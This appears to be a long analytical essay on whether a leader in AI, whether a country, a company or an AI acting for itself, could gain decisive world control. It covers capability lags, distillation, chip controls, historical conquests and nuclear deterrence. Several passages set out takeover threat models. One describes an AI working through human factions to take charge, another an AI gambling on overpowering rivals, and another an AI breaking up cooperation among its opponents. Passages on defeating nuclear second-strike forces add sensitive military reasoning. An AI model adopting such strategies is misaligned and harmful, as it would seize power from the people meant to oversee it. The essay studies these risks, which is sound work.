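Kokotajlo disagreed when the two discussed the essay. He argued that once AI systems do the research, hardly any humans will know the important secrets, so few people could leak them and rivals couldn't place a human spy among the researchers. The leader should also be harder to hack because its AI is better. If rivals tried to copy its products, engineers working at human speed might need months or years to understand a new machine, and by then the leader would have replaced it with something better.

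Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but doubted that they account for much copying now, compared with sales and publications. He also asked why copying should speed up less than invention, when the copier has AI too and starts with more clues. Kokotajlo replied that the follower's AI would be much worse. Davidson accepted that this could matter a lot in a fast software intelligence explosion. He estimated that six months might then give the leader the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. A country using the follower's AI, he thought, might well be too slow to copy anything useful.

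They still disagreed about what would happen next. Davidson pointed out that software progress must slow eventually, and the follower would then get AI that was about as good. If rebuilding the physical economy took many more years, the follower would have time to catch up. Companies that make essential machines, such as ASML, could also refuse the leader's terms and wait six months for the follower. Kokotajlo expected the industrial expansion to overlap with the software one, so that the leader would already control most of the useful factories and robots by the time its rival had comparable AI.

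Davidson's argument is stronger if the leader wants money, since it then has a reason to sell, while Kokotajlo's is stronger if the leader wants power and can wait. They agree that the result depends partly on how fast robots can build more robots, but neither has good evidence of how fast that would be.

### How far ahead the leaders are now

The leading American companies are close together in capability. In Epoch AI's capability index for May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so OpenAI's lead over the other three amounts to about two to four months. The order is uncertain, because the margin of error on each score is more than ten points wide. First place passed from Google to OpenAI in December 2025, back to Google in February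 2026 and back to OpenAI in March.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are somewhat further behind. Epoch AI put their average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. The lag varies with the task. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was about 7 months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs in September 2026, and 6 to 7 months for hacking ability in October.

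China makes most of the best open-weight models, so its lag behind the United States is similar. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months, but the company had chosen which tests to report. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public, so its estimate is probably more reliable. A few weeks later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged about equal overall to an American model from six months earlier.

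All of these estimates are rough, because companies release models at intervals and scores rarely match exactly. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that the lag looks longer if the follower is compared with the model scoring just lower, and shorter if it is compared with the one scoring just higher. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, between GPT-5, which was eight months older, and Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older.

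Other measures show a gap of only a few percent, but that is compatible with a lag of several months. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. The eight-point gap between open and closed models on Epoch's index is similarly small, at about 5% of the top score, yet it equals the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

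A lead of a few months can also make a large practical difference. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3, released that month, did so in none. Kimi K3 did better on a simulated attack on a company network, completing an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

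These comparisons mostly cover models that companies have released or shared with testers. Companies also use stronger models internally, and outsiders have no good measure of how much stronger. Tech Jack Solutions, summarizing Epoch's work, notes that open models may therefore lag by more than four months. But followers have unreleased models too, so the error in the public figures depends on how much further ahead the leader's internal models are than the followers', each measured against the company's own public models. If an American company's internal model is four months ahead of its public one and a Chinese company's is one month ahead, the public figures understate the gap by three months. The error would grow if the leader stopped releasing its best models, as Kokotajlo expected leading companies to do early in a takeoff.

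### Learning from a rival's answers

One reason for the short lags is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The follower can ask the better model a large number of questions and train its own to produce similar answers, without knowing how the better model works or stealing its code. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models for distillation. It concluded that distillation could undercut American restrictions on chip sales, because it lets Chinese developers build on abilities that their rivals paid to develop.

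Distillation has limits as a way to catch up. A follower can learn only from models it can query, so it always trails the leader's public releases. It also needs enough chips to train and run the resulting model. The leader can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, or prevent it by keeping its best models private, though it would then lose the income from selling them.

### Chip controls as a brake

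A government may be able to keep advanced chips from rivals even if it can't stop ideas from spreading, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Chinese developers had partly avoided earlier American export controls by renting computing power in data centres abroad. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

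The rule came as OpenAI and Anthropic were making distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both as attacks on methods that Chinese companies had long relied on. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that the two measures were already delaying major models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, usually releases a major model every six months. It would expect to need 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, which would be longer than the recent average but well below the maximum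 of 14 months since 2023.

The gap between the United States and China therefore seems to have narrowed until about October 2026 and is now likely to widen. The trend for open-weight models is less clear. Their overall lag grew slightly in early 2026, but UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that their lag in hacking ability had fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 months by the summer. Epoch's October estimate of 6–7 months might mean the lag has started to grow again, though the two organizations used different tests. Among the top American companies, the leader has changed too often to show a trend.

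Chip controls make it more likely that one country will get far ahead, but they have much less effect on whether one of those companies will, because all of them can buy the same chips.

Current leads would be decisive by Kokotajlo's standard only if progress sped up so much that a few months' lead was worth 30 years of ordinary progress. For a seven-month lead, technology would have to advance at about 50 times its ordinary rate. For a three-month lead, like those between the top companies, it would have to advance at 120 times that rate. The speed-up would have to include weapons and factories as well as software, and the follower would have to stay just as many months behind.

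## How far the leaders of earlier transitions and conquests got

The closest precedents for a large technological lead are the spread of modern humans, the spread of farming, and the Industrial Revolution. The leaders of these transitions gained a great deal, but no single agent ended up in control of the world. The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are a different kind of precedent, because in each a few hundred men with a limited technological lead began the overthrow of a state of millions.

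### Modern humans and early farmers

Hanson treats the transitions as jumps in the growth rate in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. World population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years once they farmed. World output now doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore became roughly 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Another jump of that size would make output double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson says a week to a month, which is faster than his own ratios imply.)

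Modern humans came closest to winning everything. Neanderthals and several other kinds of human were alive 100,000 years ago, and only *Homo sapiens* is left. Hanson writes in *History of Transition Inequality*, on Overcoming Bias, that our ancestors passed through a few bottlenecks, in which at most a few thousand people gave rise to everyone now alive. Later waves of migrants out of Africa seem to have almost completely displaced earlier ones. The replacement wasn't total, since the migrants had children with Neanderthals, and most people outside Africa still carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA. It also took tens of thousands of years, and no single agent directed it, because the winners lived in many small bands that never acted as a unit.

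The first farmers gained less. Hanson estimates that incoming farmers contributed about 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, while the rest descended from locals who learned to farm quickly enough to survive. Ancient DNA has since suggested a higher figure for much of Europe, where the early farmers descended mostly from migrants from what is now Turkey. But farming was hard to monopolize, because neighbours could watch it being done and people in several regions, including China and Mexico, invented it independently. Farmers eventually occupied most of the world's fertile land, but they were divided among a huge number of separate villages and, later, states.

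### Britain's lead in industry

Britain is the clearest case of a single country leading a transition. The usual long-run estimates give these shares of world output:

| Year | Britain | All Western Europe | United States | Western Europe and its offshoots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 18% | 0.3% | 18% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 22% | 0.1% | 22% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 23% | 1.8% | 25% |
| 1870 | 9.0% | 33% | 8.8% | 43% |
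| 1913 | 8.2% | 33% | 19% | 54% |
| 1950 | 6.5% | 26% | 27% | 57% |
| 2001 | 3.2% | 20% | 21% | 45% |

The offshoots are the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

On these figures, the eightfold rise that Davidson cites in his Forethought essay fits the whole period from 1500 to 1870, and much of that rise came before the Industrial Revolution. From 1700 to 1870, Britain's share only tripled. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose as much as Britain's did after 1700, the United States would reach about 53% of world output, not 73%, and barely pass Davidson's 50% threshold. China, which he thinks could reach two thirds if it led, would miss the threshold at about 45%.

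Britain's share peaked at 9% partly because growth was so slow. According to Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, output per person grew by only 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. At that rate, a country 50 years ahead of another is just 27% richer per person. Other countries also copied British methods. In 1870, only Australia had higher output per person than Britain, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016). Yet Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* reports that American industrial workers were already 50% more productive than British ones that year, and American manufacturing workers twice as productive by the eve of the First World War. The United States had overtaken Britain in income per person by the start of the 20th century, and Germany did so later. Broadberry attributes both more to workers leaving agriculture than to the copying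 of British industry.

Britain couldn't have industrialized alone either. Hanson quotes an economic model of the period in Overcoming Bias' *Britain Was Too Small*. British income per person rose by 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s. In the model, it would have risen by only 5% if high trade barriers had cut the country off from foreign markets and raw materials. Losing only the Americas would have mattered little, because Britain could have bought cotton, sugar and timber elsewhere. Hanson concludes that the real unit of the Industrial Revolution was Western Europe. Several of Britain's trading partners went on to industrialize too.

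The 9% figure leaves out Britain's empire. India produced about 12% of world output in 1870, so Britain and India together produced about 21%. That is a better measure of how much output the British government could influence, though the government could not direct the Indian economy as it pleased.

### Europe's share of the world's land

Europe as a whole gained a much larger share of the world's territory than of its output. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (History News Network), the historian Philip Hoffman calculates that Europeans, whose continent is about 8% of the world's land, conquered 84% of the globe between 1492 and 1914. In a review of Hoffman's book, also titled *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Turchin adds that much of the rest was not truly independent. China, for example, had lost two Opium Wars.

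The 84% includes former colonies. The United States and the independent countries of Latin America cover about a fifth of the world's land, so European governments ruled somewhat over 60% of it in 1914. Industry was responsible for only part of this expansion, since Europeans had already taken about 35% of the world's land (again counting former colonies) by 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had barely begun outside Britain. According to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, Hoffman attributes Europe's dominance to its more advanced gunpowder technology.

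All this land belonged to competing governments. The largest empire, Britain's, covered a quarter of the world's territory, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Western Imperialism, 1880–1914*. European dominance had collapsed before 1950, according to Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources*, and the collapse began when the leading powers went to war with one another in 1914.

Western Europe and its offshoots together produced more than half of world output in 1913 and 1950. By Davidson's threshold they could in principle have outgrown everyone else, but by 2001 their share had fallen to 45%. They had no common government, had fought two world wars against each other, and sold machines and know-how to countries such as Japan that then grew faster than they did. This doesn't refute Davidson, because growth was far slower than in his scenario. But it supports his worry that technology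 would spread, and it suggests that a majority of world output gives little advantage to a bloc that doesn't act as one.

Colonial history also bears on Davidson's argument that robots built in Germany with American AI would spread the technology. Kokotajlo replied, in their discussion of the Forethought essay, that Europeans had built factories, mines and railways across Africa, America and India, often through peaceful trade, and had come to dominate those places anyway. Davidson accepted the analogy and found it chilling. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the colonies later became independent, but didn't expect anything similar after an AI-driven industrial expansion. He may be right, but in the one case of this kind we have observed, owning the machines in a country gave Europeans control for only a few generations.

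### Do later transitions favour the leader less?

Hanson thinks the leaders' advantage has shrunk with each transition. A small group of early humans left descendants everywhere, while later populations descended from both the first farmers and the people they met. Western Europeans were about 18% of the world's population in 1500, and Hanson doubts that more than half of people today descend from them. He concludes that they multiplied their share by less than 2.5, though going from 18% to 50% would multiply it by 2.8.

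In *Outside View of Singularity*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests three reasons why the leaders of later transitions displaced fewer people. First, the economy now doubles in fewer generations. If a generation lasts 25 years, a doubling took 10,000 generations for hunter-gatherers, 36 for farmers, and less than one in the industrial era. If a head start lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling, its holders now have much less time to outbreed everyone else. Second, people have become better at sharing ideas. A trait that spreads only by inheritance can't become universal unless its owners displace everyone else, but people can learn farming from a neighbour or engineering from a book. Third, economies have come to depend on each other over larger areas, which makes it harder for a small group to displace its partners. Hanson therefore expects only moderate inequality from the next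 transition, rather than anything like an AI in a basement taking over the world.

Hanson's measure is a poor guide to singletons because it counts descendants, and a government can rule people without replacing them. Britain ruled India with very few settlers, which would hardly show up in a count of descendants. Measured by the land that the leaders came to rule, the industrial era was extremely unequal, whereas no early farming people controlled territory on several continents. His trend therefore seems real for ancestry, but it is doubtful that it holds for power. Hanson does acknowledge that Western Europeans gained more in output than in descendants.

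The causes Hanson gives may not all apply to AI. He concedes that the argument from generations depends on how long a generation is. A company can copy an AI system in minutes or hours, so even if the economy doubled every month, many rounds of copying would fit into each doubling, which would be closer to the hunter-gatherer case. One reader replied to his point about sharing ideas that farmers and manufacturers couldn't hide their methods, whereas a company can keep its AI's code on its own servers. The short lags between today's AI companies support Hanson's view so far, and so does their dependence on a worldwide supply chain for chips.

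Yudkowsky disputed the list of transitions itself in his published debate with Hanson. He thought farming set too low a standard for comparison with machine intelligence. This is probably the main disagreement about the precedents. We should expect advanced AI to spread as farming and industry did if it is like a new way of producing things, but if it is more like the arrival of human brains, the relevant precedent is a transition in which nearly all the rivals disappeared.

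### Cortés and Pizarro

The earlier transitions all took generations, and nobody was trying to take over the world. The Spanish conquests in the Americas were deliberate and quick. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses them to argue that a small force can sometimes seize a large territory without an overwhelming technological lead. He was answering the view that an agent would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. He isn't a historian and took his figures from Wikipedia, so they are approximate.

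Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. An uprising drove the Spaniards out in 1520 with heavy losses. Cortés then organized a general revolt with the Tlaxcalans and other peoples who resented Aztec rule, while smallpox killed many on all sides. For the final assault in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

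Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and just as a civil war was ending. He asked for a peaceful meeting with the victorious emperor, ambushed him and took him captive. Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner for months, then killed him. He allied with some of the Inca generals to take the city of Cuzco and installed Manco Inca as a puppet ruler. Manco later escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but failed to retake Cuzco. The Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572.

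Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain Cortés's conquest of Mexico. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered it. He thinks the Spaniards were also more skilled in strategy and diplomacy, because of their experience in earlier conquests. The AI equivalent would be a system that works through human factions by advising them and ends up in charge of the side that wins.

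The Spaniards' allies did most of the fighting. Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan, and many historians see its fall as largely a war between Mexican peoples. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's account, because recruiting allies is part of the method he describes. But it means the conquest depended on many people already wanting the Aztecs gone and misjudging what the Spaniards would do afterwards. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

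Disease is a more serious problem for Kokotajlo's argument. On one estimate, Mexico's population fell from 7.5 million in 1500 to 2.5 million in 1600. Much of that loss came after the conquest, so it helps explain why Spanish rule lasted as well as how it began. When readers pressed him on this, he qualified his claim, saying that small forces can conquer large areas at least "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the qualification after reading three long histories.

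The best case for withdrawing the qualification is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, yet he didn't need a plague or civil war to win. But Albuquerque wanted ports, and he left the great Asian empires standing. The two conquests that did bring down an empire both coincided with an epidemic. The qualification therefore seems worth keeping for the conquest of whole states, although a capable AI might be able to cause the chaos itself.

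Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual cases. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and he went looking for a third example only after predicting that one would exist. That is fair, but the cases aren't independent, since Pizarro probably learned from Cortés. The Spaniards also had failures. The Mapuche of southern Chile kept Spain out of most of their land for more than two centuries, and the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Neither people had a single emperor for the Spaniards to capture. A very centralized state may therefore be easier to take over than a collection of independent ones, and the world is not centralized.

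These conquests also involved only a small share of the world's people. In 1500, all of Latin America held about 4% of them by the same set of estimates, and perhaps 10% by higher ones. Someone trying to repeat such conquests worldwide would have to defeat rivals who could see what had happened to the first victims, and some of those rivals now have nuclear weapons.

The conquerors also failed to keep what they took. Cortés had invaded against orders and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. The Spanish crown later curtailed his power, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. Pizarro's men fought each other in a civil war. Lasting control went to the distant Spanish government, which had contributed little to either campaign but which the conquerors relied on for recruits, supplies and legal title. An AI system that no longer needed its makers for anything would not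 be in the conquerors' position.

### How much weight the precedents can bear

None of the three transitions has produced a singleton, but three is a very small sample. If each had a 63% chance of producing one, all three would still fail to do so about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). The record is therefore evidence against the idea that transitions nearly always put one agent in charge, but it is consistent with almost any lower probability. Adding the Aztec and Inca conquests wouldn't help much, because neither conqueror had any prospect of ruling the world.

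Not every transition was a fair test of whether one agent can take everything. Early humans and early farmers had no means of governing a continent, so a singleton was impossible however large their lead. Only the industrial era had telegraphs, railways and steamships, which made government at that distance practical, and it produced several empires of worldwide reach at once. Large shifts of power occurred in all of these cases, but most of the evidence on that question comes from the industrial transition.

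The cases differ in what happened to the losers. Other kinds of human disappeared almost completely, while hunter-gatherers, Indians and Mexicans suffered terribly in places but left many descendants. Conquerors can tax defeated people of their own species, put them to work and marry them, and the defeated can learn whatever gave the conquerors their advantage. Machines that could do all the work themselves would have much less reason to keep a defeated population, and people might be unable to learn what made the machines superior.

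## Whether a leader can disarm or overpower its rivals

Cortés and Pizarro attacked empires that had no way to strike back at Spain. A country or company that led in AI would face nuclear-armed states, which could also ally against it or sabotage its work before it finished. These obstacles, and the leader's willingness to confront them, determine P(C|L), the chance that an agent with a large lead gains control.

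### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had very few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, the usual example of an advantage left unused. According to Department of Energy figures, its stockpile was 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

American war plans called for more atomic bombs than the country had. According to Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*, the war plan Trojan called for 147 bombs, about three times the 1948 stockpile, to be dropped on 70 Soviet cities. Its successor, Offtackle, called for 220 bombs on 104 cities, more than even the 1949 stockpile. Planners expected about 70% of those bombs to reach the right areas.

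They also doubted that bombing would settle a war. In the *Harmon Report* (1949), a committee of American officers estimated that an attack on 70 cities could kill up to 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties. But the committee expected the damage to Soviet industry to be temporary, and didn't think bombing alone would force a surrender or seriously weaken the leadership's hold on the country.

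Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares a lead in superintelligence to having the atomic bomb, and treats the strike on the Soviet Union that von Neumann wanted in 1947 as an automatic win. The United States had only 13 bombs, so a strike would more likely have started a long war. The United States could have kept building bombs while the Soviet Union had none, and might eventually have won, but it would then have had to govern the largest country in the world.

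American leaders also had political reasons not to attack. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment says they thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and that they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Nobody knows how much these concerns would have mattered if victory had been quick and easy. American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is therefore weak evidence about how a leader with a truly decisive advantage would behave.

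### Would a machine take the risk?

Bostrom expects a machine to hesitate less than a government, partly because human groups are usually averse to risk and rarely bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. A machine might not have this aversion.

Suppose a leader controls a quarter of the world's resources, and an attack would leave it with either everything or nothing. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, it gains on average from any attack with more than a 25% chance of success. If value rises only with the square root of resources, the quarter it already has is worth half as much as the whole world, so an attack needs a more than 50% chance of success. Most governments would want far better odds than that. A machine might therefore attack with an advantage that a government would consider too small.

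Being a machine does not make an AI value twice the resources twice as much. An AI that could achieve its aims with a small share of the world would have little reason to gamble on overpowering its rivals. Even one that wanted as much as possible would do better to wait if its chances of winning were improving, or to trade if a war would destroy the factories it hoped to gain.

Bostrom's other main reason is that a machine has no internal factions. Grace similarly argues that in 1945 the United States as a whole might have dominated the world, but a small group inside it would have found that hard. An AI made up of copies with identical goals would face less threat from its own members. This seems a stronger argument than the one about risk, because AI systems can be copied and governments can't. But it applies only to an AI that acts for itself, since an AI that works for a government is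 still subject to that government's divisions.

### How large a project would have to become

A private project starts out tiny compared with the rest of the world. In Grace's 2014 reading group on *Superintelligence*, Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. That would make it equivalent to a $10 trillion economy, about an eighth of world output at the time. He noted that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

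The gain a project needs depends heavily on its budget. One that spends $50 billion a year, which is no longer an extraordinary sum in AI, would need only a 200-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion.

One reader, diegocaleiro, replied that the project might not have to outcompete the whole economy, because it could aim at a narrower target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what other people produced. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which also takes a lot of people and equipment. He thought a very productive company was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start confiscating other people's. But he allowed that if some resource, such as the ability to do AI research, suddenly became far more valuable, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

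Christiano also conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but he would have been surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. That expectation now seems too optimistic. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, had the impression that AI experts and nuclear weapons experts were hardly talking to each other.

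### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Even a country that outgrew every other could not safely invade a nuclear power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to change this. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first, so relative size matters much less than it used to. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

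Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which strength and skill decide the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. AI could make a country far stronger than China, but that country still wouldn't care about ruling China as much as the Chinese government cares about surviving.

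This protection depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discuss three ways to take that ability away. An attacker could destroy all of its enemy's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles fired in return.

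Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar is of little use under water, and modern submarines are very quiet compared with the ocean around them. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but covering the oceans would take an enormous number of sensors, some in waters the enemy defends, and the enemy could jam or mislead them. Since one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, an attacker that missed one might gain nothing from destroying the others.

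Missiles on trucks, which Russia and China use, look more vulnerable. Spotting vehicles in huge numbers of satellite images is the kind of task that AI does well. But the defender can respond with decoys, camouflage and faster vehicles, none of which require advanced AI.

Missile defence would have to stop hundreds of warheads in less than 30 minutes, and decoys cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means, and Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo.

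Winter-Levy is least certain about attacks on command networks, because AI might make hacking far more effective. In Senate testimony reported by The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND raised a similar worry that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that left the victim unable to retaliate in kind. But cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent nuclear retaliation. British submarines carry sealed orders from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the country, and the Soviet Union designed a system to retaliate automatically if its leadership was gone.

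An attacker would have to succeed against all of these forces at once, without a rehearsal. Suppose it must destroy 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and has a 99% chance against each. If those chances are independent, it will destroy all 110 only 33% of the time (0.99^110 ≈ 0.33). To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it would need a chance of about 99.99% against each. The chances aren't independent, since one flaw in the sensors could hide many launchers, but the attacker couldn't find out how closely they were linked without starting a war. Lalwani doubts that a president would stake the country on an AI's assurance that it had found every weapon.

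Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could overcome these difficulties. He thinks disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. If AI did most of the engineering, the leader's costs would fall and its rival's would not. The leader could then afford satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The rival could build more missiles, but each might cost more to build than to counter. Pimpale also expects more accurate weapons to reduce deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one.

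His cost figures don't fully support this. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, until AI lowers the price of the interceptor to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts only a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. Pimpale breaks down the spending of two rocket companies. If AI did all their research and administration for free, their total costs would fall to 31–51% of the present level, a factor of only two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which he does expect. But a leader with an economy many times larger than its rival's might not need such a favourable cost ratio, because it could outspend the rival.

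Winter-Levy thinks the danger arises when AI improves faster than the threatened states adapt to it. During parts of the Cold War, the United States was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realize, because the Soviet navy was slow to respond, but the United States could never find them all. If a leader filled the oceans with sensors, its rivals could see it happening and would probably have time to react. They might not notice if the leader only became much better at analysing data it already had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion, but they expect governments to take much longer to test and adopt a new capability than AI takes to invent it.

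A leader might also settle for disarming a rival only partly. Many academics think there is little point in destroying 90% of a large arsenal, because the other 10% could devastate the attacker. The American government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the government is right, AI could strengthen a leader's threats well before it could disarm a rival completely. An AI acting for itself might not care about cities, in which case a threat to destroy them would deter it only if it still needed the people, power stations and data centres in or near them.

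Fearon's side has the stronger argument as long as leads last only months and new weapons take years to build. That argument would be much weaker if AI and robots could build the weapons before rivals responded. Nuclear weapons also would not stop a leader from outgrowing its rivals, the scenario Davidson imagines. A country that produced 99% of world output but had to leave a few nuclear-armed states alone would not be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, though it would be well placed to become one.

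### Alliances and sabotage

Weaker states can combine against a leader, as they did against Napoleon and Nazi Germany. In Grace's reading group, Christiano argued that even in wartime, countries would share technology with their allies until at most a handful of factions remained. An alliance against the leader could do a lot without fighting, especially if it included the makers of essential chip equipment. But it would have to form before the leader was too far ahead to stop, and the leader could offer some of its members better terms, as Cortés did with the Tlaxcalans. An AI might also break up cooperation among its opponents; diegocaleiro compared this to the Italian mafia undermining the police.

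Rivals could also sabotage the leader's AI projects before its lead became decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build their *Superintelligence Strategy* around this possibility, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect other states to disrupt its projects, by anything from hacking to missile attacks on data centres. This expectation may deter every state from trying. In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predict that neither China nor Russia would stand by if an American monopoly on power were imminent, and that the United States might threaten sabotage to stop a Chinese one.

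In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz doubts that states would be so sure of one another. Each must believe that its rivals take superintelligence seriously, that they will try to stop it, and that they will either succeed or escalate to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to prevent it, and nuclear weapons are much easier to recognize than the approach of superintelligence. But Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared being subjugated.

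Mowshowitz also asks what a few months of delay would achieve, even if the sabotage worked. It might achieve a lot if the leader was only a few months ahead. A seven-month delay would erase the average American lead over China since 2023 if it hit all the leading American companies. If it hit only one, the others would take its place. Sabotage could prevent a decisive lead without stopping superintelligence, but rivals might have to repeat it. Mowshowitz expects sabotage to become harder as AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors.

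It is less clear whether these threats would keep the peace. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation gives the highest growth, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. This supports the prediction that states would resort to sabotage, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would make them hold back, since both sides carry it out in the model. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM has no stable equilibrium and makes miscalculation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to their critics that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn those threats into a stable deterrent.

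In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that states act on what they believe about AI. A state that fears a disarming first strike may attack the leader to prevent it, even if such a strike is impossible. This makes a peaceful rise to dominance less likely, but it could also give the leader a reason to hide its progress or strike early.

### A leading company and its own government

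A company would have to deal with its own government before it could challenge anyone else's. Bostrom expected that governments would monitor the leading projects or take them over if they took an intelligence explosion seriously. One reader in Grace's group thought a government would find it easier to nationalize the most successful projects than to ban every project. Successful projects have large budgets and well-known staff, while a small secret one might escape notice.

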